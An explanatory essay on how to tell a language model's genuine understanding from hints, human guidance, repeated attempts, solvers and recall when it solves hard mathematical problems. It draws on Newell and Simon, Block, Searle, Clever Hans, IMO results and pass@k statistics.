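# How to tell understanding from prompting and search in AI solutions to hard problems

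## What understanding and search mean in problem solving

Large language models are computer programs that continue text, and companies train them on a large part of the internet. In 2026, people began to settle long-standing open problems with them. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes to a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, lists the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory among the early cases. But we can learn little from a correct solution about how the model found it. The model may have understood the problem. It may also have had a decisive hint, a thousand tries, a conventional program to do the hard part, or somebody else's answer in its training data. How the model found the solution makes a large difference to how well it will do on the next problem, which may come without a hint or a published answer.

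A small puzzle shows the difficulty. A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, cover it exactly? They cannot, because each domino covers one square of each colour, while the removed corners have the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, used this puzzle in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). Its key idea, meaning the observation that makes the problem solvable, is to look at the colours, after which the counting is routine.

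A language model could come to print this exact argument in several ways. It may have tried a few placements, noticed that the colours never balance and worked out why. The user may have added "think about the colours" to the question, or run the model two hundred times and kept the one answer that held up. The model may have passed the puzzle to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. It would then have had the result that no covering exists before it wrote any explanation. Or it may have reproduced the argument from its training text, which is by far the most likely explanation for this puzzle, since Newell and Simon were already calling it a standard example fifty years ago. The printed argument is the same in all five cases, so rereading it can't show which one happened.

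### How a language model produces an answer

The program splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. In one of Williamson's examples, "echidna" becomes three tokens. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps so that the model assigns a higher probability to real text. Further training turns this next-token predictor into a model that answers questions.

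The random draw makes two runs on the same question differ. Suppose the model gives three possible openings of a solution probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. About ten in a hundred runs will take the second opening, and those ten may go on to a quite different argument because every later token depends on all the earlier ones. Researchers call each independent run an attempt or a sample, and often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

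The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it answers, including the question, instructions, hints and any earlier attempts that the user pastes in. The model processes hints and the question in the same way, as tokens that shift the probabilities of what comes next. A sentence about colours, for example, can make the model almost certain to open a solution in a way it would otherwise choose one time in a hundred. The model's reasoning trace, the text it writes on its way to an answer, also shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Companies often publish only summaries of these traces.

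Most impressive results involve more than a model and a prompt. A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate solution, such as a human referee, a few lines of code that test a number, or a proof assistant like Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A solver is a conventional program, such as a SAT solver or a computer algebra system, that searches or calculates for the model. The harness is the code that connects these parts. It starts the attempts, calls the tools, sends drafts to another copy of the model for criticism and prompts the model to revise them. When a company announces that its AI has solved a problem, the solution may have come from the model alone or from a harness that runs many models and tools.

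Williamson argues that a system which predicts text very well must have some understanding, because prediction can require any amount of it. The example is a page from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry* with one symbol hidden. A reader who knows some geometry and has seen the previous page can name the symbol with near certainty. I accept this as an answer to people who say that token-by-token prediction is only a statistical game and that a model therefore cannot understand anything. It is much weaker evidence that a model understood a particular problem it solved. Hartshorne's book is famous, and a model that had memorised the page would fill the gap just as well.

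### Problem solving as search

The classic description of problem solving in AI comes from the same lecture as the chessboard. For Newell and Simon, stating a problem means specifying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Solving it means generating candidates until one passes. This definition of search is broad. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a program could try one number after another for X. It could also subtract CX from both sides, subtract B and divide by A − C, so that each step leads towards the answer and it never has to backtrack. Both procedures generate and test, but the second uses the form of the equation.

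In a hard problem, several moves usually look possible at each step, and each leads to several more, so the possibilities form a tree. If every point has B branches and the solution is D steps down, there are B^D paths to that depth. Ten options at each of six steps make 10^6, or 1,000,000, paths. A program that keeps only the two best options at each step has 2^6, or 64, paths to follow. Dropping unpromising paths before working them out is called pruning.

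The gain from this pruning comes entirely from judging which options are promising, and that judgement is knowledge about the problem. Suppose that only one of the million paths is a solution. If the program keeps two of the ten options at random at each step, the right one survives a step with probability 1/5, so the solution survives all six steps with probability 1 in 15,625, or 64 in a million. Random pruning therefore cuts the work and the chance of success by the same factor and gains nothing. If the program instead puts the right option among its best two 90% of the time, the solution is among the 64 remaining paths 53% of the time. If it does so 99% of the time, the solution is among them 94% of the time.

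Newell and Simon concluded that when solutions are distributed at random, one system can do better than another only by luck. On their view, when there is a pattern, intelligence consists in detecting it and using it to choose the next step, and the amount of search is a poor measure of intelligence. So search can involve understanding. A mathematician who considers ten approaches and dismisses eight at a glance is searching, and being able to dismiss them that quickly is a good part of what we mean by expertise. Search should make us doubt a model's understanding when the model makes up for missing judgement by trying a large number of possibilities.

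A large search can make up for a lot of missing judgement. In the 1970s chess programs grew trees that could reach a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined around 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Newell and Simon had been wrong to think brute force an unpromising route to good chess. Deep Blue also had chess knowledge built into it, but it had far less selective judgement than Kasparov, and a spectator could not have known this from the moves.

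The lecture also makes an observation about memory that blurs the line between understanding and the other influences. Chess masters recognise a very large number of patterns (Newell and Simon put it on the order of 50,000), and a pattern that suggests the right move makes search unnecessary. Some recall is therefore part of any expert's understanding, and it would be odd to count it against a model that it was trained on a lot of text. The difficulty arises when the model recalls the solution to the exact problem it was given.

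In the chessboard problem, trying out placements of dominoes is a search through possible coverings. The colour argument avoids that search by describing the problem in terms of colours instead of positions. Newell and Simon suspected that finding the better description is also a search, through possible representations rather than possible solutions, and they regarded the space of representations as largely unexplored. If they were right, what feels like a flash of insight may be a search through a small number of well-chosen ways to look at the problem.

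### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers usually begin by separating understanding from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that one can know that it is raining by opening one's eyes, without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding is harder to get and concerns how things connect. Mathematicians such as William Thurston make the same distinction when they ask for more than a correct proof. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes being bothered for years by a question about configuration spaces and imagines an AI settling it. The result would be welcome, but the work would not be done until a human could see why the answer is true. Whether the reader understands is a separate question from whether the model does, since a model could recite a clear proof by rote or find a deep one and explain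 it badly.

In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) gives a good example of how knowing why a result is true can help. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 and 13 are sums of two squares, and so is 65 = 8² + 1². One proof multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearranges the terms into (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². It is correct but doesn't explain why the result holds. The other proof uses complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Each has a norm, a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Sums of two squares are the norms of such numbers, so the product of two of them is also a sum of two squares. A reader of the second proof can do more than a reader of the first. Replacing i by the square root of −2, for instance, changes the norm to a² + 2b², so numbers of that form must also multiply to give numbers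 of that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 5² + 2·2².

Many philosophers define understanding by what it enables a person to do. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), analyses understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. A person who has it can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason from the conclusion, and they can do both for cases that are similar but not identical. This last requirement is the most useful for testing. If one white and one black square are cut from the chessboard, instead of two corners of the same colour, the colours balance and 31 dominoes can always cover the rest, wherever the two squares were. Someone who had learned only that a board with two missing squares is impossible to cover would get this wrong.

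Avigad defends a similar view for mathematics. If we ask a teacher what it means to say that a student understands complex analysis, the teacher will describe problems the student can solve and theorems the student can apply. Avigad takes such answers literally. On his view, understanding a concept means having a set of abilities, which has vague boundaries and depends on context. Understanding a proof includes being able to discover it and others like it. In *Understanding in mathematics* (2024), Hamami and Morris describe understanding a proof as rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. On both accounts, verifying a proof line by line is not enough to understand it.

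Avigad also connects understanding to the search tree. Proving a theorem takes a long, precise sequence of steps with an overwhelming number of options at each one, and understanding guides the reasoner through them. On this view, pruning the tree well is an exercise of understanding. Avigad deliberately keeps the account neutral about the reasoner. A student, a symbolic algorithm, a neural network and a community of mathematicians can all have the relevant abilities, and how each implements them is a question for other sciences. This neutrality makes the account convenient for testing language models.

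It also doesn't rely on impressions. The philosopher Henk de Regt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, separates the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Bad explanations, such as conspiracy theories, can be very satisfying. Language models write fluent explanations of wrong arguments as well as right ones, so a reader's sense that a model understands an idea should count for little until the model has used it.

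A workable definition of understanding for testing purposes is a grasp of why a solution works, which a model shows by finding, explaining, reusing and adapting the idea behind it. This definition leaves open whether a system could show all these abilities and still understand nothing.

### Understanding as a kind of inner process

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could converse sensibly without being intelligent. His target was the idea behind the Turing test, that a machine counts as intelligent if its typed conversation passes for a person's. He first strengthens this idea by defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which the second party's contributions make sense. The list is vast but finite, and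 the programmers store it in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. The judge replies, and the machine looks up the conversations that begin with those three lines. It can answer sensibly for the full hour, whatever the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because any intelligence in its answers is the programmers'.

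Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. In a second example that supports this, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. Jones plays brilliant chess but may know almost nothing about it. Most people will stop admiring Jones when they learn the method, which suggests that our ordinary concept of intelligence already includes a condition on how behaviour is produced.

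Block argues that the machine can refute a claim about what intelligence is even if nobody could build it, because it only has to be conceivable. Assuming 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words (a figure he calls arbitrary) and a conversation of a hundred sentences, he calculates that there are 10^1500 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Amending the definition of intelligence to require sensible answers without an exponential explosion of search or storage concedes that the inner process matters, because the amendment is a condition on that process.

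I think Block's reply succeeds as a point about the concept. (Not everyone agrees. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself reveals its lack of intelligence.) But someone who tests a language model is asking what a good performance by an actual machine is evidence for. The size of the table matters a great deal to that question, because a real model has limited storage and time. If it answers a wide range of questions that nobody could have listed in advance, it cannot be looking up the answers. It has to exploit something that the cases have in common, which is much closer to what we mean by understanding. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) makes a related suggestion, that well-chosen definitions make a proof easier to comprehend by shortening it, and that the same sort of compression can shrink the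 space a prover has to search for new results.

This evidence is stronger when the problems are more numerous, more varied and further from anything in print, and when the model has little time and few attempts. A lookup table needs only one entry to recite the chessboard argument. Resource limits rule out a table of everything, but not a table of every famous problem, and Block pointed out that a smaller table with a bag of tricks might get through a conversation as well as most people do.

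John Searle goes further than Block in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. Chinese speakers pass in questions, and by following the rules the person produces good answers in Chinese without understanding any of it. Searle infers that running a program, however good, can never be sufficient for understanding, since the person does everything that a computer does. The best-known reply is that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word. The dispute continues, and experiments on language models will not settle it, because if Searle is right, a model could pass every test without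 understanding anything. Tests of ability are informative either way, because they show what a model can do with an idea without help.

### Taking the influences away

Experiments can show which part of the success depends on each outside influence. In an ablation, the experimenter removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how much worse the system does. For the chessboard problem, the experimenter would delete the remark about colours from the prompt, allow a single attempt, switch off the SAT solver and block access to the web. Recall is the hardest influence to remove, because nobody can delete a page from a trained model at will. Experimenters therefore usually choose a problem free of contamination, which means that neither the solution nor much of it appears in the training data or on any page the model can reach. The success that remains under all these conditions is the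 best available estimate of the model's own contribution.

Removing one influence at a time can mislead. Suppose a model solves a problem in 3% of single attempts without a hint and in 95% with one. With a hundred independent attempts and a perfect checker, it will succeed about 95% of the time even without the hint. If an experimenter starts with both the hint and the extra attempts, removing either one alone lowers success from nearly 100% to about 95%. Each therefore seems unimportant, although removing both lowers success to 3%.

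## What the prompt and the human contribute

In the early 1900s a Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with one foot. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew it, and 8% of the time when no person could see the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 of these right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew both numbers.

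Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 2 out of 35 when he couldn't. Without meaning to, the questioner bent forward slightly after asking, which started Hans's tapping, and jerked his head up a little at the right number, which stopped it.

Tests that were only partly blind had misled earlier observers. With smaller blinders, Pfungst often could not tell whether Hans had peeped, and 72% of the answers in those doubtful trials were right. Anyone who counted those trials as blind would have concluded that the horse didn't need to see. In a supposedly blind test, Hans also named the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was present and knew those four answers.

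The same thing can happen in a chat. A user who knows the answer to a yes-or-no question asks "are you sure?" after a wrong answer and thanks the model after a right one. A model that changes its answer whenever the user challenges it will always end on the right answer, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

### Five kinds of prompt content

Encouragement in a prompt may improve an AI's results even though it contains no mathematics. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evolutionary procedure keeps the best of them. Four mathematicians who used it for several months found that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said they don't know why. Their impression comes from using the system, not from a controlled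 comparison.

A format specifies how the model should set out its answer. Huang and Yang (2025) print a long one in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. It requires the model to give a summary, a sketch of the method and then a proof with every step justified, and to offer partial results if it can't find a complete solution. The same wording would fit any competition problem.

A plan sets out what to do, in what order, and often what to skip. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with AI agents, describes a researcher who arrives with intuitions, partial results, failed strategies and promising directions. A list of failed strategies narrows the model's search before it starts, using work that someone else has done.

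A prompt can name a technique to use, such as induction. It can also give away the key idea, as "think about the colours" does for the chessboard problem.

The boundaries are not always clear in practice, so a useful test is whether someone who had read the problem but didn't know a solution could have written the sentence. Requests for effort or a particular format always pass, as does "Work out some small cases first." "Try induction" is harder to place because it depends on who wrote it. It is a reasonable guess from someone who has just read a question about whole numbers, but if the writer knows that the solution uses induction, it gives away part of that solution, much as the questioner's head movement did.

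People also help after the first prompt, in ways that don't look like hints. They choose which partial answer to pursue, send the model back when an argument looks weak and decide when to stop. Suppose a model offers four ways forward at each of five points, and a mathematician picks the right one every time. The mathematician has selected one of 4^5, or 1,024, routes without writing any mathematics. Some harnesses are designed to include human help. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), the harness writes a report for a mathematician when the agents get stuck. The mathematician diagnoses the obstacle and adds strategic guidance, and the agents resume from the same point. The finished proof may not show how often a mathematician stepped in.

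The person directing the models may know little mathematics. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, Abramov (2026), a programmer and self-described "math noob", describes spending a month of free time getting models to produce a Lean proof of a fifty-year-old conjecture by John Conway. The conjecture concerns factorisation among the omnific integers, which extend the whole numbers to include infinite ones. Abramov chose the field and asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to pick the open problem. The key ideas probably did not come from Abramov. But Abramov contributed a month of decisions about where to spend effort, which matters to anyone who wants to know what the models would have done unattended.

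### Measuring a hint

The direct way to measure a hint's effect is to run matched attempts with and without it. The experimenter keeps the rest of the prompt, the model version, settings, tools, time limit and checker the same, and hides from the grader which group each answer came from. Since encouragement alone may help, a third group should get an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

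Suppose a hint raises a model's success rate from 2% to 40%, a factor of 20. Suppose also that the model knows k methods, picks one at random for each attempt, and succeeds with probability sᵢ when it picks method i. Without the hint, its success rate is the average, (s₁ + … + sₖ)/k. If the hint names the first method, the rate becomes s₁. The average is at least s₁/k, so the hint multiplies the success rate by at most k, and by exactly k only if every other method always fails. A factor of 20 therefore requires at least 20 methods. Choosing among 20 equally likely methods takes about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20), where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options.

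This calculation assumes that the hint only selects a method. If the hint also helps the model carry the method out, part of the factor comes from that help. The calculation also assumes that the model would otherwise choose all the methods equally often, which is rarely true. We can drop this second assumption by letting q be the share of unhinted attempts that use the named method. Selecting the method can then multiply success by at most 1/q, so a factor of 20 from selection alone requires q to be 5% or less. This version is more useful because an experimenter can measure q by reading the unhinted attempts. If 30% of them already try induction, naming induction can explain a factor of at most 3.3, and any larger factor means that the hint also did something else.

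The success rates also have to be accurate, which takes many attempts when one of them is 2%. If 2 of 100 attempts succeed in one group and 40 of 100 in the other, the results are consistent with a true ratio between the rates of about 5 to 80. With 1,000 attempts in each group and the same observed rates, the range narrows to about 13 to 31, or 3.7 to 5 bits.

The figure is also a minimum. If a model already succeeds half the time, giving it the complete solution can only double its success rate, so the calculation would put the solution at one bit. Hard problems with low starting success rates are the best place to measure hints, although they also take the most compute.

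The effect of a hint can also be measured in attempts. At a 2% success rate per attempt without the hint, about 25 independent attempts have a 40% chance of including a correct solution, the same chance as one attempt with the hint, but someone still has to recognise which solution is correct.

### Two hints at the Mathematical Olympiad

Huang and Yang carried out part of this experiment. In July 2025 they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, days after their release. Their harness collects several draft solutions and has the model improve each one. It then prompts the model to grade each solution and list the errors, has the model correct them, and repeats the cycle. The harness accepts a solution that passes grading five times. It solved five of the six problems, but for two of them Huang and Yang had added a sentence to the prompt.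 For Problem 1 they wrote "Let us try to solve the problem by induction", and for Problem 2 they recommended analytic geometry.

Problem 1 shows how much work remains after a hint such as "try induction". It concerns a triangular grid with n points along each side, and n lines that together pass through all the points. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny, and the answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every n from 3 upwards. The induction depends on showing that, for n above 3, at least one line must run along a side. The sides contain 3n − 3 points in total. A line that doesn't run along a side meets them in at most two points, so n such lines cover at most 2n of these points, which is too few. Removing the line along the side, which isn't sunny, and the points on it leaves the same problem for n − 1. The hint directs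 the model to look for a reduction of this kind, but the model still has to find it.

Huang and Yang argued from the start that the hints only saved computation, since any system that explores several approaches would assign one agent to induction. They later tested this by deleting the two sentences and changing nothing else in the code. The pipeline solved both problems again but used more computation. So the hints were not necessary, but it is less clear how much they helped, because the discussion includes no figure for the extra computation and no success rates with and without the hints. This result could have come from a hint worth two bits or one worth eight.

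The parts of the prompts that contain no mathematics made a measurable difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% on the Olympiad when MathArena, an independent evaluation project, took the best of 32 answers, while the full pipeline scored about 85.7%. MathArena then ran the pipeline on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. Huang and Yang had published their code before that competition, so they could not have fitted the prompts to its problems. This test is the closest one here to Pfungst's trials in which nobody knew the answer. However, the gain comes from the whole procedure of drafting, checking and correcting, and these scores don't separate the effect of the prompts' wording from that of the extra computation.

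### Gowers's session with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

Research problems seldom allow such clean comparisons. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers recounts how the model produced what he considers PhD-level work in combinatorics without any mathematical input from him. He took the questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson. They concern a set A of k whole numbers and the sums of h members of A, repeats allowed. The number of distinct sums depends on A, and the problem is to find how large the members of A must be allowed to get so that every possible number of sums is achieved by some choice of A.

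| Stage | What people supplied | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers | Gowers chose the question. Nathanson had published a construction with numbers up to 2^k − 1. | A construction with numbers of order k², the best possible, in 17 minutes |
| Sums of two different numbers | Gowers asked for the same result. | The result |
| Sums of h numbers, first improvement | Gowers asked the general question. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had published the work that gave an exponential bound. | A bound exponential in roughly the square root of k, in 17 minutes |
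| Sums of h numbers, polynomial bound | Gowers asked the model to push further and to check some technical statements. Rajagopal contributed a question about one component. | New sets, a check and a proof, in 23 minutes, plus 32 minutes to write them up |
| Final check | Gowers checked the first argument. Rajagopal judged the later ones correct or almost certainly correct. | Drafts in the style of a preprint |

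The polynomial bound is the most interesting row. Rajagopal had built his sets partly from geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, which grow exponentially. Because each term is four times the one before, a known number of sums coincide. Through Gowers, Rajagopal asked the model whether much smaller numbers could give similar sumset sizes. The model replaced the chain of multiples with pairs. It took numbers whose short sums never coincide except by reordering, and added four times each number to the set. Each pair gives the kind of coincidence he needed, and without a chain the numbers stay polynomial in size. Rajagopal calls the model's first improvement a routine modification of his work, but he considers this idea original and says he would be proud to have found it after a week or two.

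Gowers's "zero" accurately describes his own contribution, but the model also built on Rajagopal's paper and received a question from Rajagopal. That question identified the component that made the numbers large and described what a replacement would have to do, so it amounted to a plan. The key idea was the model's, as Rajagopal says he had no idea whether such sets existed or how to begin constructing them. Gowers describes the same step more loosely, saying that the model and Rajagopal had both speculated about what a polynomial bound would need, and that he then asked the model to try. The post paraphrases the prompts, so readers can't tell how far they narrowed the search. Matched attempts with and without Rajagopal's question would show this.

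### Disclosing human input

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to report how much an AI contributed to a mathematical result and how significant the result is. It comes from the Google DeepMind team behind Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. Level H means that the core mathematics is human and the AI's part minor, level C that both contributed something essential, and level A that the AI generated the core content without essential human intervention. Significance runs from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). The team grades a paper on certain constants in arithmetic geometry A2, which means publishable and essentially autonomous, and four of Aletheia's solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős A0. A human can pose the question without lowering the autonomy grade. If a conversation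 with a model inspires a mathematician to find the key idea, but the model contributes no mathematics itself, the result is level H.

One letter leaves out a lot, so Feng and colleagues add a "Human-AI Interaction Card" that lists who did what in order. The card for a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo has three steps:

1. The authors asked for a proof of an inequality about graphs, and Gemini Deep Think gave a complete one.
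2. They asked for a harder extension, and Aletheia gave an outline with the crucial ideas.
3. They worked out the details themselves and found simpler proofs.

Each card links to the raw prompts and outputs. For level C and level A results, Feng and colleagues suggest that authors publish at least the most important prompts and the outputs that contain the AI's essential insights. Some companies disclose less than this. Feng and colleagues note that OpenAI produced its answers to First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems, with human guidance that it did not disclose.

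The cards record only the exchange that worked, but a reader also needs the failures to estimate what a model can do unaided. Lee and Seo gave their second question to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Feng and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but not on the card. They also say that Lee and Seo's paper and two others grew out of a wider benchmarking effort in which the AI made no progress on most problems.

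Other groups grade autonomy differently, and the same level can mean different things. In *The Agentic Researcher*, the top level is 4, at which a person still brings the idea and regularly corrects the course. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also stops at level 4, but uses it for autonomous research by AI. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, reserves level 5 for systems that set their own objectives. Its developers rated the AI in their own work at level 4 for running experiments and level 2 for designing the model's architecture, and concluded that a single level describes a whole project poorly. A record for each stage is more informative than an overall grade. In the cases documented in *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted information theory, people still formulated or selected the important questions, while the AI's part in solving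 them ranged from help with a counterexample to whole proofs.

All these schemes rely on authors to report honestly, but authors have reasons both to understate and to overstate the AI's role. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in Banach space theory, warns that if mathematicians devalue theorems found with AI and can't detect hidden use, they penalise the people who disclose it. Feng and colleagues see the opposite temptation, to exaggerate the AI's role because doing so attracts publicity. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by adjusting every account in the same direction.

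*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes that evaluators subtract every component of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The author would get credit for what remains, such as the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. Authors would still disclose AI use by function, for example "counterexample search" or "proof repair", but hiding it would gain them little because evaluators would make the same subtraction from every paper.

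Guo wants to assess people, but the subtraction is also useful for assessing models, because it shows which parts a model could have contributed. But reproducing a result is easier than finding it. A tool asked to prove a paper's third lemma is given its statement, and thinking of that statement may have been the hard part. The tool may also have had access to the paper. A fair test would start from the original question and use a model with no access to the solution.

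### Drawing out an ability or supplying the answer

Defenders of prompting can argue that a good prompt may only draw out an ability the model already has. Encouragement such as "You can do this" supplies no mathematics, and a student who proves something after the teacher says "try induction" has still proved it. Huang and Yang's later runs support this argument for their own two hints. On this view, an evaluator who removes all such prompting will underestimate the model. The argument is fair, and it applies fully to prompts that ask for effort or specify a format. It is much weaker for prompts that supply the key idea, and experiments that use them can show only what the model does with that idea.

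To test whether a hint supplied part of the answer or only saved the model some searching, an experimenter can compare it with prompts written by someone who doesn't know the solution. Before seeing the problem, this person could list 20 standard methods, and the experimenter would run the same number of attempts with each. Huang and Yang had this system in mind when they spoke of assigning an agent to induction. If one of the 20 methods succeeds about as often as the original hint, the hint only saved the model from working through the list. If every method fails and only the hint from someone who knew the solution works, the hint supplied part of the answer.

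Attempts without a hint are also informative, but a single success doesn't show that the model can find the idea reliably. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so it could in principle produce almost any proof by luck. The success rate is therefore more informative than any one success. If 1,000 unhinted attempts all fail, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, and the hint may have contributed a great deal. A 4-bit hint replaces about 16 attempts, while a 40-bit hint replaces about a trillion. Nobody will run that many, so it makes no practical difference whether the model could have found the idea without the hint.

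Human experts need hints too. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observes that experts are often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decide that a suitable person could have found it quite easily with "the right small hint". The model had no such hint in these cases. Gowers tentatively suggests that it succeeds because it can try a large number of ideas, many of them not very novel, until one works.

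## What repeated attempts contribute

A model that is unlikely to solve a problem on any one attempt may still solve it by luck if it makes many attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a single problem, this is pass@k. A model with p = 0.001 will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. More generally, when p is small, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 1/p attempts and about 95% in 3/p attempts. Someone who sees only the successful attempt can't tell this model from one that solves the problem every time.

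Experimenters have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. If 2 out of 100 are correct, the obvious estimate of pass@10 is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. This method gives slightly low figures on average, because the curve flattens as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The standard remedy, from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code, is to work out how often k attempts drawn at random from the n actual attempts would include a correct one. If c of the n are correct, the answer is

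1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For n = 100, c = 2 and k = 10, the fraction reduces to (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 0.809, so pass@10 is about 19%.

### Where the simple formula fails

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies to one problem at a time, while benchmarks report averages over many. If a model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine, its average success per attempt is 10%. With that average, the formula predicts that ten attempts will solve 65% of the problems, but the model will solve only 10% however many attempts it makes. In a real example that is nearly as extreme, Zhou and Li (2026, *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles until 28.5% of its attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts that 256 attempts will solve almost every puzzle, but they solved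 only 38.5%, because the model was reliable on some puzzles and rarely or never solved most of the others.

The formula also requires independent attempts. Separate runs with the same prompt are independent, but a harness can easily link them. Suppose a harness writes one plan and starts 100 attempts from it. The plan is good 5% of the time, and an attempt with a good plan succeeds 20% of the time, so a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success, but the real chance is about 5%, because every attempt fails when the plan is bad. Links between attempts can also help. AlphaEvolve builds new attempts on the best earlier ones, so its results can't be predicted from the success rate of isolated attempts.

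### Ten thousand attempts in 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help models that are now very weak. It reports coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, the much smaller Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

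Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the software problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

In many of these experiments, coverage rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. A natural explanation is that the problems vary in difficulty, so ten times as many attempts bring within reach the problems on which p is ten times smaller. Repeated attempts can amplify a small chance of success, but they can't help a model that has no chance. None of the Pythia models, an older family, solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

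### Picking out the right attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt gives a correct answer, but someone still has to identify that answer to use it. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of competition-style mathematics problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to select one answer per problem without knowing the solution, either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model to score the attempts. The best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Taking the most common answer doesn't help when the correct one appears only three times in 10,000 attempts.

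The model can also judge its own solutions. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes how MathArena produced its "best of 32" scores for the 2025 Olympiad. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, then compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament until one was left. If only one of the 32 is correct, it has to win five rounds. It will win all five only 33% of the time if the model picks the correct solution in 80% of comparisons, and 59% of the time if the model does so in 90%. MathArena had found that this method nearly doubled scores on earlier proof problems, but xAI's Grok 4 still scored only 12% on the Olympiad, or 21% with a different prompt.

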